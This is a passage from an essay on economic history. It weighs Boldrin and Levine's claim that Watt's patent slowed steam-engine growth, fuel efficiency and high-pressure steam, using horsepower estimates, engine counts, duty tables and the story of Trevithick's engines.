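The firm prepared for the patent's end by doing what Scherer thought it would have done without a patent. Edgar, in *The engine makers*, describes how the partners' sons built a new works at Soho to make engines ready for sale. Their most troublesome competitor was Matthew Murray of Leeds, a mechanic who had learned about Watt's engines by adjusting one at the flax mill where he worked. By 1803 the firm was also preparing a case to overturn Murray's patents, and Edgar reports that William Murdock built models to show how closely Murray's designs resembled his own.

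According to an 1847 book about the colliery engineer Benjamin Thompson, quoted by the Hopkin Thomas Project, many new firms began making engines of Watt's type after 1800, but they aimed to make cheap engines, which performed less well than Boulton & Watt's. Boulton & Watt "for many years afterwards kept up their price and had increased orders". Boldrin and Levine conclude that being first would have rewarded the partners well enough without such a long patent.

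The passage is weak evidence for that. It was published almost half a century later and gives no number of orders. More importantly, the firm that competed in 1800 had spent twenty-five years building its reputation, skilled staff and capital, much of it out of royalties. In 1783 it had been selling engines for seven years, was deep in debt, and depended on Wilkinson for most of its ironwork. If anyone had been free to use the condenser, Wilkinson could have sold complete engines himself, and by 1787 he was building them even without a licence.

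## Did engine building and fuel efficiency stall under the patent?

If the royalties of the 1790s were profit, the case for the patent's last years depends on how much harm the patent did in those years. Boldrin and Levine think it did a great deal. They say that Britain added about 750 horsepower of steam engines a year during Watt's patents and more than 4,000 a year in the thirty years that followed. They also say that fuel efficiency changed little under the patent, then rose about fivefold between 1810 and 1835.

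### Horsepower

Boldrin and Levine's notes show that they got 750 horsepower a year by subtracting a stock of 5,000 horsepower in 1760 from 35,000 in 1800 and dividing by forty years. Watt had no patent for the first nine of those years and sold no engines for about the first fifteen, so the average doesn't really measure growth under the patent.

The comparison also leaves out compounding. A stock that grows by the same percentage every year adds more horsepower each year. Going from 5,000 to 35,000 horsepower in forty years takes growth of 5.0 per cent a year. At that rate, the stock would have reached about 151,000 horsepower in 1830, an average addition of nearly 3,900 a year, or five times the earlier average annual figure. Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, puts the stock in 1830 at 165,000, which means growth of 5.3 per cent a year.

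A fairer test would start in 1775. Crafts gives no horsepower figure for that year, but engine counts allow a rough estimate. Builders had put up about 390 engines by 1760 and 540 by the end of 1774. If horsepower rose in proportion, it grew from 5,000 in 1760 to about 7,000. New engines may have been larger than old ones, so 10,000 is a generous estimate.

The figure for 1800 has also moved. Bottomley (2024), in *Stationary steam power in the United Kingdom, 1800–70*, reports that later refinements put it nearer 40,000 than 35,000, and Kitsikopoulos (2023), in *The Extent of Steam Power Diffusion in Britain, 1774–1800*, also revises it upward. A higher figure for 1800 raises growth before that year and lowers it afterwards. The compound rates, in per cent a year, are as follows:

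| Stock in 1800 (horsepower) | 1775–1800, starting from 7,000 | 1775–1800, starting from 10,000 | 1800–1830 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35,000 | 6.6 | 5.1 | 5.3 |
| 40,000 | 7.2 | 5.7 | 4.8 |

Growth was faster after 1800 in only one of the four cases, and only slightly. Crafts's own rates, which allow for the growing workforce, also show no speed-up. Steam horsepower per worker grew by 4.3 per cent a year from 1760 to 1800 and by 3.9 per cent a year from 1800 to 1830.

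The 1830 figure is the least reliable here, because the government's factory returns covered only textile mills before 1860 and historians have had to interpolate. Bottomley tested the much broader return of 1870 by counting the engines in one county, Suffolk. He found 3,618 horsepower in the industries the return was supposed to cover, while the inspectors had recorded 1,792. His estimate of national capacity in 1870 is 60 per cent above the usual one. If the 1830 figure is too low by the same proportion, capacity that year was 264,000 horsepower, and it had grown from 40,000 in 1800 at 6.5 per cent a year, which is within the range of growth rates for the patent years.

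So the horsepower record gives no good reason to think that growth sped up or slowed down when the patent expired. The patent may still have held growth back, since total horsepower might have grown faster in the 1780s and 1790s if anyone had been free to build the best engine.

### The engine count

Most of what historians know about eighteenth-century engines comes from one list. John Kanefsky, then a doctoral student at Exeter, began it in the 1970s with John Robey, a publisher of local history who kept a card index of engines. They wanted to test the historian John Harris's 1967 estimate that Britain had built perhaps 1,330 engines by 1800. Kanefsky recorded each engine's date, place, type and use where he could find them, and in 1980 they published a total of more than 2,000.

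*The early diffusion of the steam engine in Britain, 1700–1800* (Nuvolari, Verspagen and von Tunzelmann, 2011) uses a later version of the list, with 2,279 engines, and attributes 479 of them to Boulton & Watt. Jennifer Tann, who worked through the firm's papers, thinks 479 is too many and counts 449. The list has since grown to more than 2,500 entries.

Nuvolari and colleagues count 97 Newcomen engines (including a few of Savery's pumps) up to 1733, 442 from 1734 to 1774, and 616 from 1775 to 1800. Adding the 479 Watt engines makes 1,634 and leaves 645 unaccounted for. Nearly all of these must date from the patent years, because only Newcomen engines and Savery pumps were available before 1776. They presumably include the engines of Hornblower and Bull, the known pirates, and many engines of unrecorded type.

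On that reading, builders put up about 1,740 engines between 1775 and 1800, or 67 a year, compared with 11 a year in the previous four decades. Construction of Newcomen engines, which anyone could build, rose from 11 a year to 24, and over half of the century's Newcomen engines were built while Watt held his patent. Those engines make up 56 per cent of the engines from that period identified as either Newcomen's or Watt's, and 35 per cent of all 1,740. Boulton & Watt's share of the 1,740 was 26 to 28 per cent. Aizenman's lower figure of 22 per cent is close to the firm's share of engines built over the whole century.

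The list has biases in different directions. Kanefsky explains in *Early Engine Database* that for 38 per cent of the engines, the date is only that of the first surviving mention. A colliery engine might have been working for many years by then, so some of the engines dated to the patent years are older than listed. Even if a fifth of the engines dated to those years were built earlier, the yearly rate of building would still have nearly trebled after 1775.

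Kanefsky thinks the biggest gap in the list is the "huge number of small engines" that foundries built for textile mills and other factories from the late 1780s. Few of these makers left detailed records, except those Boulton & Watt pursued for piracy. Boulton & Watt's own archive survives, so the missing engines are mostly its competitors'. The list records when an engine was built but not when it was scrapped, and it gives dimensions for fewer than half of the engines that Boulton & Watt didn't produce. The horsepower totals are therefore much less certain than the counts.

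### Coal prices and the choice of engine

Buyers had good reasons to keep ordering Newcomen engines. Nuvolari and colleagues compared the number of engines of each type built in each county between 1775 and 1800 with the county's coal price, controlling for coal output, mills, blast furnaces, waterwheels and population. In the 41 counties with known prices, each extra shilling per ton of coal was associated with 0.7 fewer Newcomen engines and no detectable difference in the number of Watt engines. When they divided all 84 counties into cheap-coal and expensive-coal groups, a county with expensive coal had 6.2 fewer Newcomen engines and 3.6 fewer Watt engines than a similar county with cheap coal.

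Engine totals for the century show how much the two markets differed. Northumberland, a major coal county, acquired 163 Newcomen engines and 20 of Watt's. London, which brought its coal from a distance, had 44 Newcomen engines and 77 of Watt's.

The patent's royalty would have affected the choice of engine most where coal was neither cheap nor expensive. In the earlier example with invented prices, a mine owner with coal at four shillings a ton took fifteen years to recover the extra £1,000 that a Watt engine cost. Without the royalty it would have taken him ten, and he would probably still have bought the Newcomen engine. With coal at £1 a ton, removing the royalty would have cut the time from three years to two, and he would have bought Watt's engine either way.

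The patent could also have kept the £1,000 itself high by excluding builders who might have made a cheaper engine with a separate condenser. Many firms built such engines after 1800. The regressions cannot measure this effect because the patent applied in every county at once.

Nuvolari and colleagues also found that Watt engines spread quickly. On average, a county took 18 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent of its eventual number of Watt engines, against 68 years for Newcomen engines. This is weaker evidence for the firm than it seems, because the data stop in 1800 and the eventual number is a guess from a short run of years. In Lancashire, where the firm had built 74 engines, the best-fitting curve levels off at 697.

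Meanwhile the older Newcomen engine kept improving. In the early 1790s Francis Thompson and the Manchester foundry of Bateman & Sherratt found ways to make it drive cotton machinery more steadily. The number of steam engineers also grew. *British engineering skills in the age of steam* (Kitsikopoulos, 2017) reports little more than a dozen active between 1706 and 1775 and at least 60 in the last quarter of the century, as high wages drew skilled men from related trades.

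### The monopoly that ended in 1733

Britain had a steam monopoly before Watt's. Thomas Savery held a patent on raising water by fire, and Newcomen sold his own engine under it in partnership with Savery. After Savery died in 1715, a syndicate known as the Proprietors took over the patent and managed it until it expired in 1733. They licensed builders in the coalfields and charged royalties of up to £350 a year.

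Builders put up about four engines a year between 1710 and 1733, and about eleven a year over the next four decades. Historians have generally blamed the royalties for the slow start, and Nuvolari and colleagues think these counts give that view some support. But like Boldrin and Levine's comparison, this one doesn't isolate the effect of the royalties, because most new machines spread slowly at first and few people in 1715 knew how to build an engine. The Proprietors' licensees helped train the first generation of builders, and one licensee, Henry Beighton, drew up a table of proportions for engine parts. Even in the early 1780s, only four ironworks in Britain could cast the cylinders in iron.

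The Proprietors' monopoly should also have hurt buyers more than Watt's did. A mine owner in 1720 who disliked their terms had to go back to horses or waterwheels, but one in 1785 who disliked Boulton's terms could order a Newcomen engine from a local millwright. Yet engine building rose less than threefold after the Proprietors lost their patent, but about sixfold while Watt still had his.

### Duty up to 1800

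The second charge, that fuel efficiency hardly changed, fares better. Pole's *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine* has most of the measurements of duty, in millions:

| Year | Engines measured | Average duty |
|---|---|---|
| 1769 | 15 Newcomen engines near Newcastle | 5.6 |
| 1778 | 2 Newcomen engines at Poldice, Cornwall | 7.0 |
| 1793 | 17 Watt engines in Cornwall | 19.6 |
| 1798 | 21 Watt engines in Cornwall | 15.8 |

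As Cornish mines replaced their Newcomen engines with Watt's, the duty of the engines at work nearly trebled between 1778 and 1793, a rise of 7 per cent a year. Nearly all of this gain in efficiency under the patent came from adopting the condenser. Later Watt engines were not clearly more efficient than earlier ones.

The engines may not have become worse after 1793 either, because the two sets of figures are hard to compare. No authentic report supports the 1793 average, though Pole saw no reason to doubt it. The 1798 figures come from a committee of five people, appointed to settle a dispute over the engines' performance. The 1798 average leaves out two engines whose results looked implausibly high, and would be 16.9 million with them included. Individual engines ranged from 6.1 to 27.5 million, so an engine's size and condition probably mattered as much as its design.

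Crafts puts coal consumption at about 30 pounds per horsepower per hour for Newcomen engines and 12.5 pounds for Watt's. With a bushel of 94 pounds, those figures convert to duties of 6.2 and 14.9 million. A typical Watt engine at work therefore probably did about 15 million, rather than the 18 to 26 million Nuvolari gives for the design.

People could also improve engines without infringing Watt's patent. Smeaton had raised the duty of the Newcomen engine from about 7 to about 10 million by improving its proportions and workmanship. When the partners agreed with the mine owners on a standard for calculating the royalty, they excluded his engines. Watt told him that "our own interest makes us except your improved engines", unless the firm could have a larger share of the savings.

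Kitsikopoulos studied 111 records of the fuel that working engines burned. Two experts of the time had published tables of the coal an engine of each size should need, and he measured how far real engines fell short of them. He finds no consistent trend for about 25 years after each type of engine appeared, and then steady progress. He attributes this to learning by doing, after a period in which engineers got used to the new mechanism. But the 25 years after the first Newcomen engines end in the 1730s, when the Proprietors lost their patent, and the 25 years after the first Watt engines end in about 1800, when Watt's patent expired. The fuel records alone therefore cannot show whether slow learning or the patents delayed improvement.

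Duty is often said to have grown by 3.8 per cent a year before 1813 and by 8.5 per cent a year afterwards. These look like simple rates, which are the total gain divided by the number of years, as a percentage of the starting value. They cannot be compound rates, because compound growth of 8.5 per cent a year would multiply duty almost eightfold in 25 years, and even Boldrin and Levine claim only a fivefold rise between 1810 and 1835.

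Converting them to compound annual rates requires the length of each period, but the results don't depend much on it. If the first period began between 1769 and 1778, the rate before 1813 was 2.3 or 2.4 per cent a year. If the second lasted between twenty and forty years, its rate was between 3.8 and 5.1 per cent. Improvement sped up to roughly twice the earlier pace, but both rates are much lower than the familiar ones.

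The dividing year is also a problem for the patent's critics. Watt's monopoly ended in 1800, so the slow period includes thirteen years of open competition, and Cornish engines began their long improvement only after 1811. If the patent had been the only obstacle, the gains should have started a decade sooner.

### What steam added to the economy

Crafts puts the yearly cost of one steam horsepower in a Lancashire cotton mill at £20.40 in both 1800 and 1830, falling to £13.40 by 1850. If rivals had been holding back much cheaper engines until the patent expired in 1800, the cost should have fallen soon afterwards. The costs he lists are coal, labour, interest and depreciation. If they leave out royalties, an owner who had been paying one did save money when the patent expired, but the engineering had hardly changed.

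*Comparative Costs of Leading British Steam Models in Relation to Water Power* gives slightly higher costs, £24 to £25 a year, for engines by Boulton & Watt and by Matthew Murray's firm in Leeds, with Murray's a little cheaper. Compound engines brought the cost below £15 by the 1840s. Water remained the cheapest source of power throughout the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, though by then the difference had become trivial.

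This is the main reason steam did so little for national productivity in the lifetime of Watt's patent. In 1800 waterwheels supplied 120,000 horsepower, more than three times as much as steam on the older estimate, and steam drew level only in about 1830. Even then steam engines made up about 1.5 per cent of the country's capital. Crafts splits steam's contribution to growth in output per worker into two parts. Between 1760 and 1800 the income from owning engines was about 0.1 per cent of national income, and horsepower per worker grew by 4.3 per cent a year, so the extra engines added about 0.004 percentage points a year. Cheaper steam power saved resources worth 0.2 per cent of national income over the forty years, which added another 0.005 points a year. The total was about 0.01 points a year, rising to 0.02 for 1800 to 1830. It reached 0.2 in the 1830s and 1840s and 0.4 in the 1850s and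 1860s, but only with railways and better engines.

Bottomley thinks this kind of calculation understates the importance of steam because it assumes that water or wind could always have done the work at a price. He found jobs even in rural Suffolk that only steam could do. Von Tunzelmann's influential 1978 estimate was that Britain could have replaced every steam engine in 1800 for 0.2 per cent of national income. It used Harris's old count of 1,330 engines, a little over half the number now known. These are good objections, but even a tenfold increase in Crafts's figure for 1760 to 1800 would bring it to only 0.1 percentage points a year, when the whole economy was growing by a little over 1 per cent a year.

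Boldrin and Levine ask whether Watt's use of the law set the Industrial Revolution back by a decade or two. If, without the patent, steam had contributed to growth at its 1800–1830 rate for twenty years before 1800, output per worker in 1800 would have been about 0.4 per cent higher. Total output was growing by 1.7 per cent a year, so the gain equals about three months of growth.

The loss could be much larger only if the patent also delayed the steam power of the mid-nineteenth century. Boldrin and Levine think it set back the high-pressure engine by about sixteen years. Sixteen years of steam's contribution at its 1830–1870 rate would come to 3 to 7 per cent of output. But Crafts attributes the later gains largely to high-pressure steam, which needed stronger boilers than anyone could make in Watt's day. Textile mills could use it economically only after the Lancashire boiler was invented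 in the early 1840s. The patent could have caused a loss that large only if an earlier start on high-pressure engines would also have led to better boilers sooner.

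## Did the patent hold back high-pressure steam?

Boldrin and Levine's sixteen years seem to run from the mid-1780s, when Watt's employee William Murdoch was experimenting with high-pressure steam, to the end of the patent in 1800. By 1802 the Cornish engineer Richard Trevithick had a high-pressure engine working, and Boldrin and Levine think the patent caused the delay. The economists George Selgin and John Turner think instead that engineers avoided high pressure mainly because they thought it dangerous, and that the patent may even have pushed Trevithick towards it.

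### The case for blocking

Watt's 1769 patent claims included engines driven "by this force of steam only". Boldrin and Levine conclude from this that the patent covered every steam engine, so nobody could work seriously on high pressure before 1800. With Nuvolari, they wrote in FEE's *Do Patents Encourage or Hinder Innovation?* (2008) that the patent gave Boulton & Watt "almost absolute control" over the engine's development. They say the best engines reached a duty of 26 million by 1792 and did not improve until 1814, when Trevithick's high-pressure design led to engines with a duty of 55 million.

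The figure of 26 million is doubtful. *Life of Richard Trevithick*, a biography by the engineer's son Francis, quotes Lean, a compiler of Cornish engine records, who reported that Watt had calculated this duty. Lean found no record of an engine achieving it. An engine at the Herland mine was measured at 27 million in 1798, though the mine's manager said it usually did 20 million. The manager also recalled that Watt inspected it, called it perfect and said nobody could expect further improvement. If he remembered correctly, Watt, who controlled the condenser, thought the engine had reached its limit sixteen years before Cornish engineers doubled its duty.

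Boldrin and Levine also point to a burst of new designs after 1800, including the engines of Bull, Trevithick and Arthur Woolf, all available by 1804. They argue that the inventors had developed these engines earlier but kept them idle to avoid Jonathan Hornblower's fate.

The dates of two of these engines don't fit. Bull was building his in the early 1790s, and Boulton & Watt took him to court for it. Woolf had no finished engine waiting. According to *The Pursuit of Efficiency and the Science of Steam* (2023), an essay on a history of technology website, he was installing an engine at a London brewery for Jabez Hornblower's firm in 1797. He stayed on as the brewery's engineer and saw Trevithick's steam carriage in London in 1803. He then realised that he could use Trevithick's high-pressure steam in the two-cylinder engine that Jonathan Hornblower had invented. Woolf's engine therefore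 depended on Trevithick's, and the patent can have delayed it only by delaying Trevithick.

Boldrin and Levine also confuse Jonathan Hornblower with his brother Jabez. They say that Jonathan lost in court in 1799, had to pay past royalties and could no longer develop the compound engine. But it was Jabez who lost in 1799, in a dispute over a different engine. *A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine* remarks that people often mistook the brothers for each other. Jonathan's 1781 patent had already run out by 1799, after he failed to have it extended.

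Jonathan still suffered from Watt's patent, because he could not freely sell an engine that used a condenser. His troubles could have deterred other engineers even without a court judgment against him. But Trevithick was not easily frightened. He spent 1792 to 1796 fighting Boulton & Watt in court on Bull's behalf.

### Selgin and Turner's reply

In a 2003 lecture, Boldrin and Levine claimed that the patent had delayed the Industrial Revolution by as much as two decades. Selgin and Turner (2006), in *James Watt as Intellectual Monopolist*, replied that the claim rested on a distorted summary of the historical record. Boldrin and Levine thanked them for correcting several mistakes and revised the story. In a draft of their chapter, *Case Against Intellectual Monopoly*, they had claimed a setback of "a decade or two", but in their 2008 book they only ask whether there was one.

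Boldrin and Levine also answer Selgin and Turner in the book, but mainly by estimating that the firm had broken even by 1783 and concluding that the last seventeen years of protection did only harm. This gives no evidence of how soon someone would have built a high-pressure engine without the patent. Selgin and Turner (2009), in *Watt, Again?*, found that the book's version of the argument kept many of the earlier version's faults.

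Selgin and Turner reply most fully in *Strong Steam, Weak Patents* (2011). They accept that high-pressure technology developed only after the patent expired, but attribute the delay to other causes, including a widespread belief that such engines were too risky. They are not defending patents in general. A reader's comment on the blog post *contra ip* (2012) quotes Selgin as saying that he and Turner "didn't pretend to refute" the wider case against patents.

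Langlois (2010), in *Intellectual Steam*, a blog post on the dispute, explains more of their reasoning. English law did not allow a patent on a general idea, so Watt's patent protected a particular device, the condenser, which a high-pressure engine can work without. Engineers of the time also doubted that high-pressure steam would save money and feared its dangers, and metalworking was not yet good enough for it. Langlois found this persuasive, although he shares Boldrin and Levine's distrust of broad patents.

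The legal argument is good as doctrine. Even Chief Justice Eyre, who favoured Watt, agreed that nobody could patent a bare principle. Watt had never made a high-pressure engine for sale, so he would have had trouble stopping someone else's. But a builder in 1790 had no ruling on the patent to rely on. Boulton & Watt could have sought an injunction and cited Watt's sentence about "this force of steam only" in support.

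The argument about the condenser also applies only to engines that release their steam into the air. The pumping engines that later saved Cornwall so much coal, including Trevithick's of 1812, used high-pressure steam with a condenser. Before 1800 nobody could legally build such an engine in Britain without Boulton & Watt's consent. The patent is therefore more likely to have delayed the most fuel-efficient high-pressure engines than the small ones that drove the first locomotives. But Cornish engineers were free to use the condenser for more than a decade before the fuel-efficient engines appeared.

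### Trevithick's engines, 1796 to 1804

Trevithick worried that an engine without a condenser would waste all its power by letting the steam escape. According to *High Pressure, Part 2*, another essay on the history of technology, he consulted Davies Giddy (later Davies Gilbert), a Cornish mathematician. Giddy told him that the loss would be fixed, equal to the pressure of the atmosphere. Trevithick would recover some of it because the engine would not have to work an air pump or lift cold water for the condenser.

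An engine without a condenser gives up a smaller share of its force as the steam pressure rises. A good condenser adds about 14 pounds of force per square inch of piston, whatever the steam pressure. Watt's steam was only 2 or 3 pounds above atmospheric pressure, so the vacuum supplied about 85 per cent of his engine's force. With steam at 50 pounds above atmospheric pressure it would supply 22 per cent, and at 145 pounds only 9 per cent.

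Trevithick had the idea before the patent expired. In 1796, when engineers were giving evidence in the Watt lawsuits, he described to Giddy an engine worked by the force of steam alone, and he made models around that time. In 1799 he rebuilt an old Newcomen engine at the Dolcoath mine, with a new boiler that supplied steam at about 6 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure. Francis Trevithick calculates that it exerted a useful force of 12 pounds per square inch, against 8.5 for Watt's engines. The conversion cost £1,300, while a new engine would have cost £2,000.

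The Dolcoath engine doesn't fit either side's argument well. Trevithick built it while the patent was in force, and it almost certainly had a condenser, since it had an air pump and a vacuum. Either he ignored the patent or the mine had come to terms with Boulton & Watt. In both cases, the patent did not prevent a modest rise in pressure, even in an engine that condensed its steam.

In 1802 Trevithick tested a much more radical engine at Coalbrookdale, an ironmaking centre in Shropshire. Its cylinder was only 7 inches across, and its pump raised a column of water 10 inches across and 35 feet high. The column weighed about 1,190 pounds, so the steam had to push on the piston with at least 31 pounds per square inch. A Watt engine working at 8.5 pounds per square inch would have needed a cylinder more than 13 inches across, with three and a half times the area, to lift the same load. Trevithick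 wrote that the local engineers thought the engine could not lift the water. After it did, they said the boiler would not keep up its pressure for five minutes, but the pressure rose from 50 to 145 pounds during the trial.

These engines sold because they were small. Many Cornish mines used horses to turn the whim, the winding machine that raised ore. Trevithick's engines cost less than Watt's to build and move, and fitted more easily beside the mine's pumping engine. People called them "puffers" after the sound and sight of escaping steam.

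Fuel economy was less impressive. Trevithick claimed a duty of 14 million for a puffer at Greenwich, and recalled that Boulton & Watt's engines with 20-inch cylinders had not exceeded 10 million when tested. The Watt pumping engines measured in Cornwall in 1798 averaged about 17 million across all engines. Most of them were far larger, though, and small engines usually waste more heat.

Trevithick patented a high-pressure engine in 1802, although the FEE article contrasts him with Watt as an inventor who did not patent his design. By October 1803 he was charging £12 12s for each horsepower that others built under the patent. He reported orders for more than 700 horsepower, which would have earned him over £8,800. Those orders equalled about 2 per cent of all the steam power in Britain in 1800. That was a good start for a new engine, but one would expect more orders if many customers had been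 waiting for Watt's patent to expire.

The locomotive, the best-known use of high-pressure steam, took longer still to develop. Trevithick began building a steam carriage in late 1800 and drove it in December 1801. On 21 February 1804 his locomotive at the Penydarren ironworks in Wales pulled ten tons of iron and seventy men more than nine miles in four hours and five minutes. On at least one later run the rails cracked under its weight, a problem that an earlier end to Watt's patent would not have solved. The locomotive was neither much faster nor clearly cheaper than a team of horses, and railways did not seriously challenge canals until about twenty years later, according to *High Pressure, Part 2*.

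### Was Hornblower's engine better than Watt's?

Boldrin and Levine call Jonathan Hornblower's compound engine significantly more efficient than Watt's and treat its suppression as the patent's clearest harm. They cite no trial of the two engines, and they refer readers to encyclopaedias and websites for details of Hornblower's.

*A Treatise on the Cornish Pumping Engine* complains that Watt's friends tried to bury Hornblower's reputation, and defends him as an ingenious man whose engines were always well made. It also shows that both men were working on the same idea, the expansion of steam, though Watt used one cylinder and Hornblower two. Watt had explained the principle to William Small in a letter of 1769, altered an engine at Soho to use it in 1776, and patented it in March 1782, a year after Hornblower patented his engine.

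In theory, steam that expands fourfold does the same total work in one cylinder as in two. Two cylinders have practical advantages, because each changes temperature less and the force on the beam is steadier. But the gain from any kind of expansion depends on how far the steam's pressure can fall.

According to figures in Francis Trevithick's biography, Watt's steam pressed on the piston with 17 to 18 pounds per square inch, measured from a perfect vacuum, but only about 8.5 pounds of that raised water. Friction and the imperfect vacuum absorbed the other 9 or so. The table assumes that these losses stay at 9 pounds however far the steam expands. It shows how much useful work the same volume of steam from the boiler can do, with the work done without expansion set at 100 in each column.

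| Expansion | Watt's steam (17.5 pounds) | Strong steam (55 pounds) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 |
| Twofold | 137 | 163 |
| Fourfold | 68 | 207 |

Expanding Watt's steam fourfold does more harm than good, because its pressure falls below 9 pounds halfway through the stroke and is then too low to overcome the losses. Steam that starts at 55 pounds, or 40 above atmospheric pressure, is still at nearly 14 pounds at the end of the stroke. The calculation is crude because losses vary between engines, but it explains why compounding gained little in the 1780s and became worthwhile once Woolf had Trevithick's high-pressure steam.

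So Boulton & Watt may have suppressed a line of research, though probably not an engine much better than their own. Hornblower's two-cylinder design gave him a good reason to try stronger steam, and he might have raised the pressure step by step if he had been free to keep building and selling his engines. Boldrin and Levine's case would be stronger if they argued this instead of claiming that Hornblower's engine was already superior.

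### Where Watt's patent had no force

The patent did not apply in the United States, where Oliver Evans developed a high-pressure engine. *High-Pressure, Part I* (2022) describes him as one of two men who led the revolt against Watt's opposition to high-pressure steam. Maryland gave Evans an exclusive right to steam wagons in 1787, but he had no high-pressure engine running until about 1802, the year of Trevithick's test at Coalbrookdale. He and Trevithick used the same boiler design, in which the hot gases pass back through the water in a flue, and almost certainly arrived at it independently.

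The inventor free of the patent was no faster than the one who lived under it, but this is weaker evidence for Selgin and Turner than it seems, because America was a much harder place to build engines of any kind. According to the Hopkin Thomas Project, Americans had plenty of sites for water mills, Britain banned the export of steam engines in 1785, and detailed information about them was scarce. American boilers and engine parts improved as craftsmen used to making stills, clocks and instruments learned to work metal on a larger scale. Britain had dozens of steam engineers and many more engines, and might have moved faster than America if its engineers had been free to try.

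France offers even less. Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot, an army officer, tested a steam cart for hauling cannon in 1769, the year of Watt's patent. He could not refill the boiler on the move, so every fifteen minutes he had to stop, let it cool, fill it and raise steam again. The cart used steam pressure without a condenser, but it was far from useful. Nuvolari (2004), in *The Making of Steam Power Technology*, credits France with important advances in understanding how steam engines worked, but dates them to the early nineteenth century.

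Britain after 1800 is a better test, because it had the engineers, the customers and no patent on the condenser. *Technical choice, innovation, and British steam engineering, 1800–50* (Nuvolari and Verspagen, 2009) finds that engineers across the country soon heard about the fuel savings of the high-pressure expansive engine. Yet the engine didn't spread widely outside Cornwall, and engine users in Lancashire, the centre of the cotton industry, still preferred Watt's low-pressure engine. Buyers who were free to choose high pressure often rejected it for decades, so many would probably have rejected it in the 1790s even without the patent.

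### What boilers could stand

At a given pressure, the strain on a boiler's wall is proportional to the boiler's width. Trevithick's boiler at Dolcoath was about 24 feet across and held steam at 6 pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure. A boiler 4 feet across, with walls of the same shape and thickness, would be under the same strain at 36 pounds. A small engine could therefore use high-pressure steam long before a large pumping engine could. Many of Trevithick's early high-pressure boilers were small, with a cast-iron shell and a wrought-iron tube inside.

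One of them exploded at Greenwich in September 1803, or not long before, while its engine was pumping water from the foundations of a corn mill. Trevithick inspected the wreck and described it to Giddy in a letter of 1 October. The boy in charge had gone to catch eels and left the engine with a labourer. The labourer thought it was running too fast and stopped it, but did not remove a spanner that was holding down the safety valve. The steam could not escape, and the boiler burst a few minutes later. Three people died at once and a fourth soon afterwards. A piece of iron weighing about 5 hundredweight (560 pounds) flew more than 125 yards.

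Trevithick asked Giddy to calculate what pressure would burst such a boiler if the casting were sound. The boiler was a globe 6 feet across with walls about an inch thick. The steam pushes the two halves apart with a force equal to its pressure times the area of a 6-foot circle, which is about 4,070 square inches. The metal around that circle has a cross-section of about 226 square inches. If good cast iron breaks at 15,000 pounds per square inch, the boiler should have held until the steam reached about 830 pounds per square inch.

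The steam is unlikely to have got anywhere near that pressure in a few minutes. A real boiler is weaker than a perfect globe because it has openings, joints and uneven walls. Somebody had also let this one get red hot the Sunday before, which burned its joints. Ironfounders in 1803 could probably make small boilers strong enough for steam at 50 pounds, if the castings were sound and nobody misused the boilers.

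Trevithick resolved never again to let the fire touch cast iron, and to fit two safety valves and a mercury pressure gauge that would blow out and release the steam if a valve stuck. He also put a plug sealed with lead solder into the boiler, so that if the water fell too low, the heat would melt the solder and let the steam escape. Watt's generation could have made all of these simple devices, so the danger alone does not explain why nobody sold high-pressure engines earlier. But engineers who had never tried strong steam did not know how cheaply they could make it safer, and the Greenwich deaths showed that their fear was reasonable.

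### Boulton & Watt's opposition

The firm used the explosion against Trevithick. He complained to Giddy that Boulton & Watt were doing their utmost to spread a false account of it in newspapers and private letters. One letter went to a man near Cardiff who was planning to order Trevithick's engines. By Trevithick's account, the firm said it had known about strong steam for a long time and would have built such engines if they had not been too dangerous to leave to "careless enginemen". It also said that Trevithick's patent was worthless because Watt had invented the idea.

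Trevithick was an angry rival, but he was writing privately to a friend and asking for evidence to use in reply, so he had little reason to invent the letter. The letter partly supports Boldrin and Levine, because in it the firm claimed high-pressure steam as Watt's invention while admitting that it had not used the idea. But Watt's patent had expired three years earlier, and the firm was trying to discredit a competitor's patent, so the letter does not show that Boulton & Watt would have sued the builder of a high-pressure engine in 1790.

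The firm had mixed motives for opposing high pressure. Watt opposed it until his death in 1819, long after his patent expired, which suggests that his fear of it was genuine. Late in life Trevithick claimed that Watt had told a scientist he "deserved hanging" for introducing it. The story is second-hand, and Trevithick may have meant the younger James Watt, who ran the business with Boulton's son. By then the firm was selling low-pressure engines from an expensive new works, so it had a commercial reason to warn customers about its rivals.

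Watt also had a technical reason for avoiding high-pressure steam. Andrew Carnegie's biography of him, reproduced on the website Electric Scotland, says that steam leaked past the piston however well Watt packed it, and that this was the chief reason he could not use high pressure. In 1803 the firm gave customers a different explanation, blaming careless workmen.

### Murdoch's carriage and the question of motive

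Boldrin and Levine name only one person, Murdoch, who had begun work on a high-pressure engine in the 1780s, and they say the patent legally barred him from developing it. Murdoch was Boulton & Watt's agent in Cornwall, and he built a model steam carriage no more than a foot tall. His employers disliked high-pressure steam and thought the carriage unpromising, and without their support he got no further. *High Pressure, Part 2* finds no evidence that he ever built a full-sized one, although Trevithick, in a letter of 1803, mentions "the large one" at a Mr Budge's foundry and asks whether it was meant to have a condenser.

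Watt included a steam carriage in his 1784 patent, so Murdoch could not simply have left and set up in competition. But while he worked for Boulton and Watt, their low opinion of high-pressure steam stopped him, and they could have refused to pay for the carriage even without a patent. Their control of the best engine probably gave that opinion more weight with other engineers. Langlois accepts that they may have influenced other inventors in this way, though he thinks their patent could not have blocked high-pressure steam.

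Selgin and Turner also rely on a guess about motive when they suggest that the patent may have hastened high-pressure steam. Trevithick had just lost a long legal fight over the condenser, which would easily explain his interest in an engine without one. But he kept building such engines after 1800, when he was free to use a condenser. Their small size and low cost were reason enough to build them, and he might have discovered those advantages without the dispute with Watt.

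The high-pressure engine came into commercial use in Britain after the patent expired. Trevithick had the idea by 1796, and no court ever ruled on whether the patent covered it. The records contain no example of an engineer who abandoned a workable high-pressure engine for fear of being sued. Boldrin and Levine infer that fear from the timing.

To get sixteen years, they also assume that Murdoch could have had a commercial engine almost as soon as he had a model. Trevithick took about six years to get from describing his idea in 1796 to the test at Coalbrookdale. At that pace, Murdoch would have reached the same stage in about 1790, twelve years before Trevithick, if he had started in 1784 with money and no legal obstacle. Even that estimate assumes he could have found customers willing to accept the risk of working near the boiler.

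## Why did Cornish engines improve after 1811?

Cornish engines did not start improving when Watt's patent expired in 1800, and many got worse. Nuvolari describes about ten years of "slackness", when mine owners enjoyed no longer paying royalties and neglected their engines. Cornish orders to Boulton & Watt stopped, and the firm called William Murdoch back to Birmingham.

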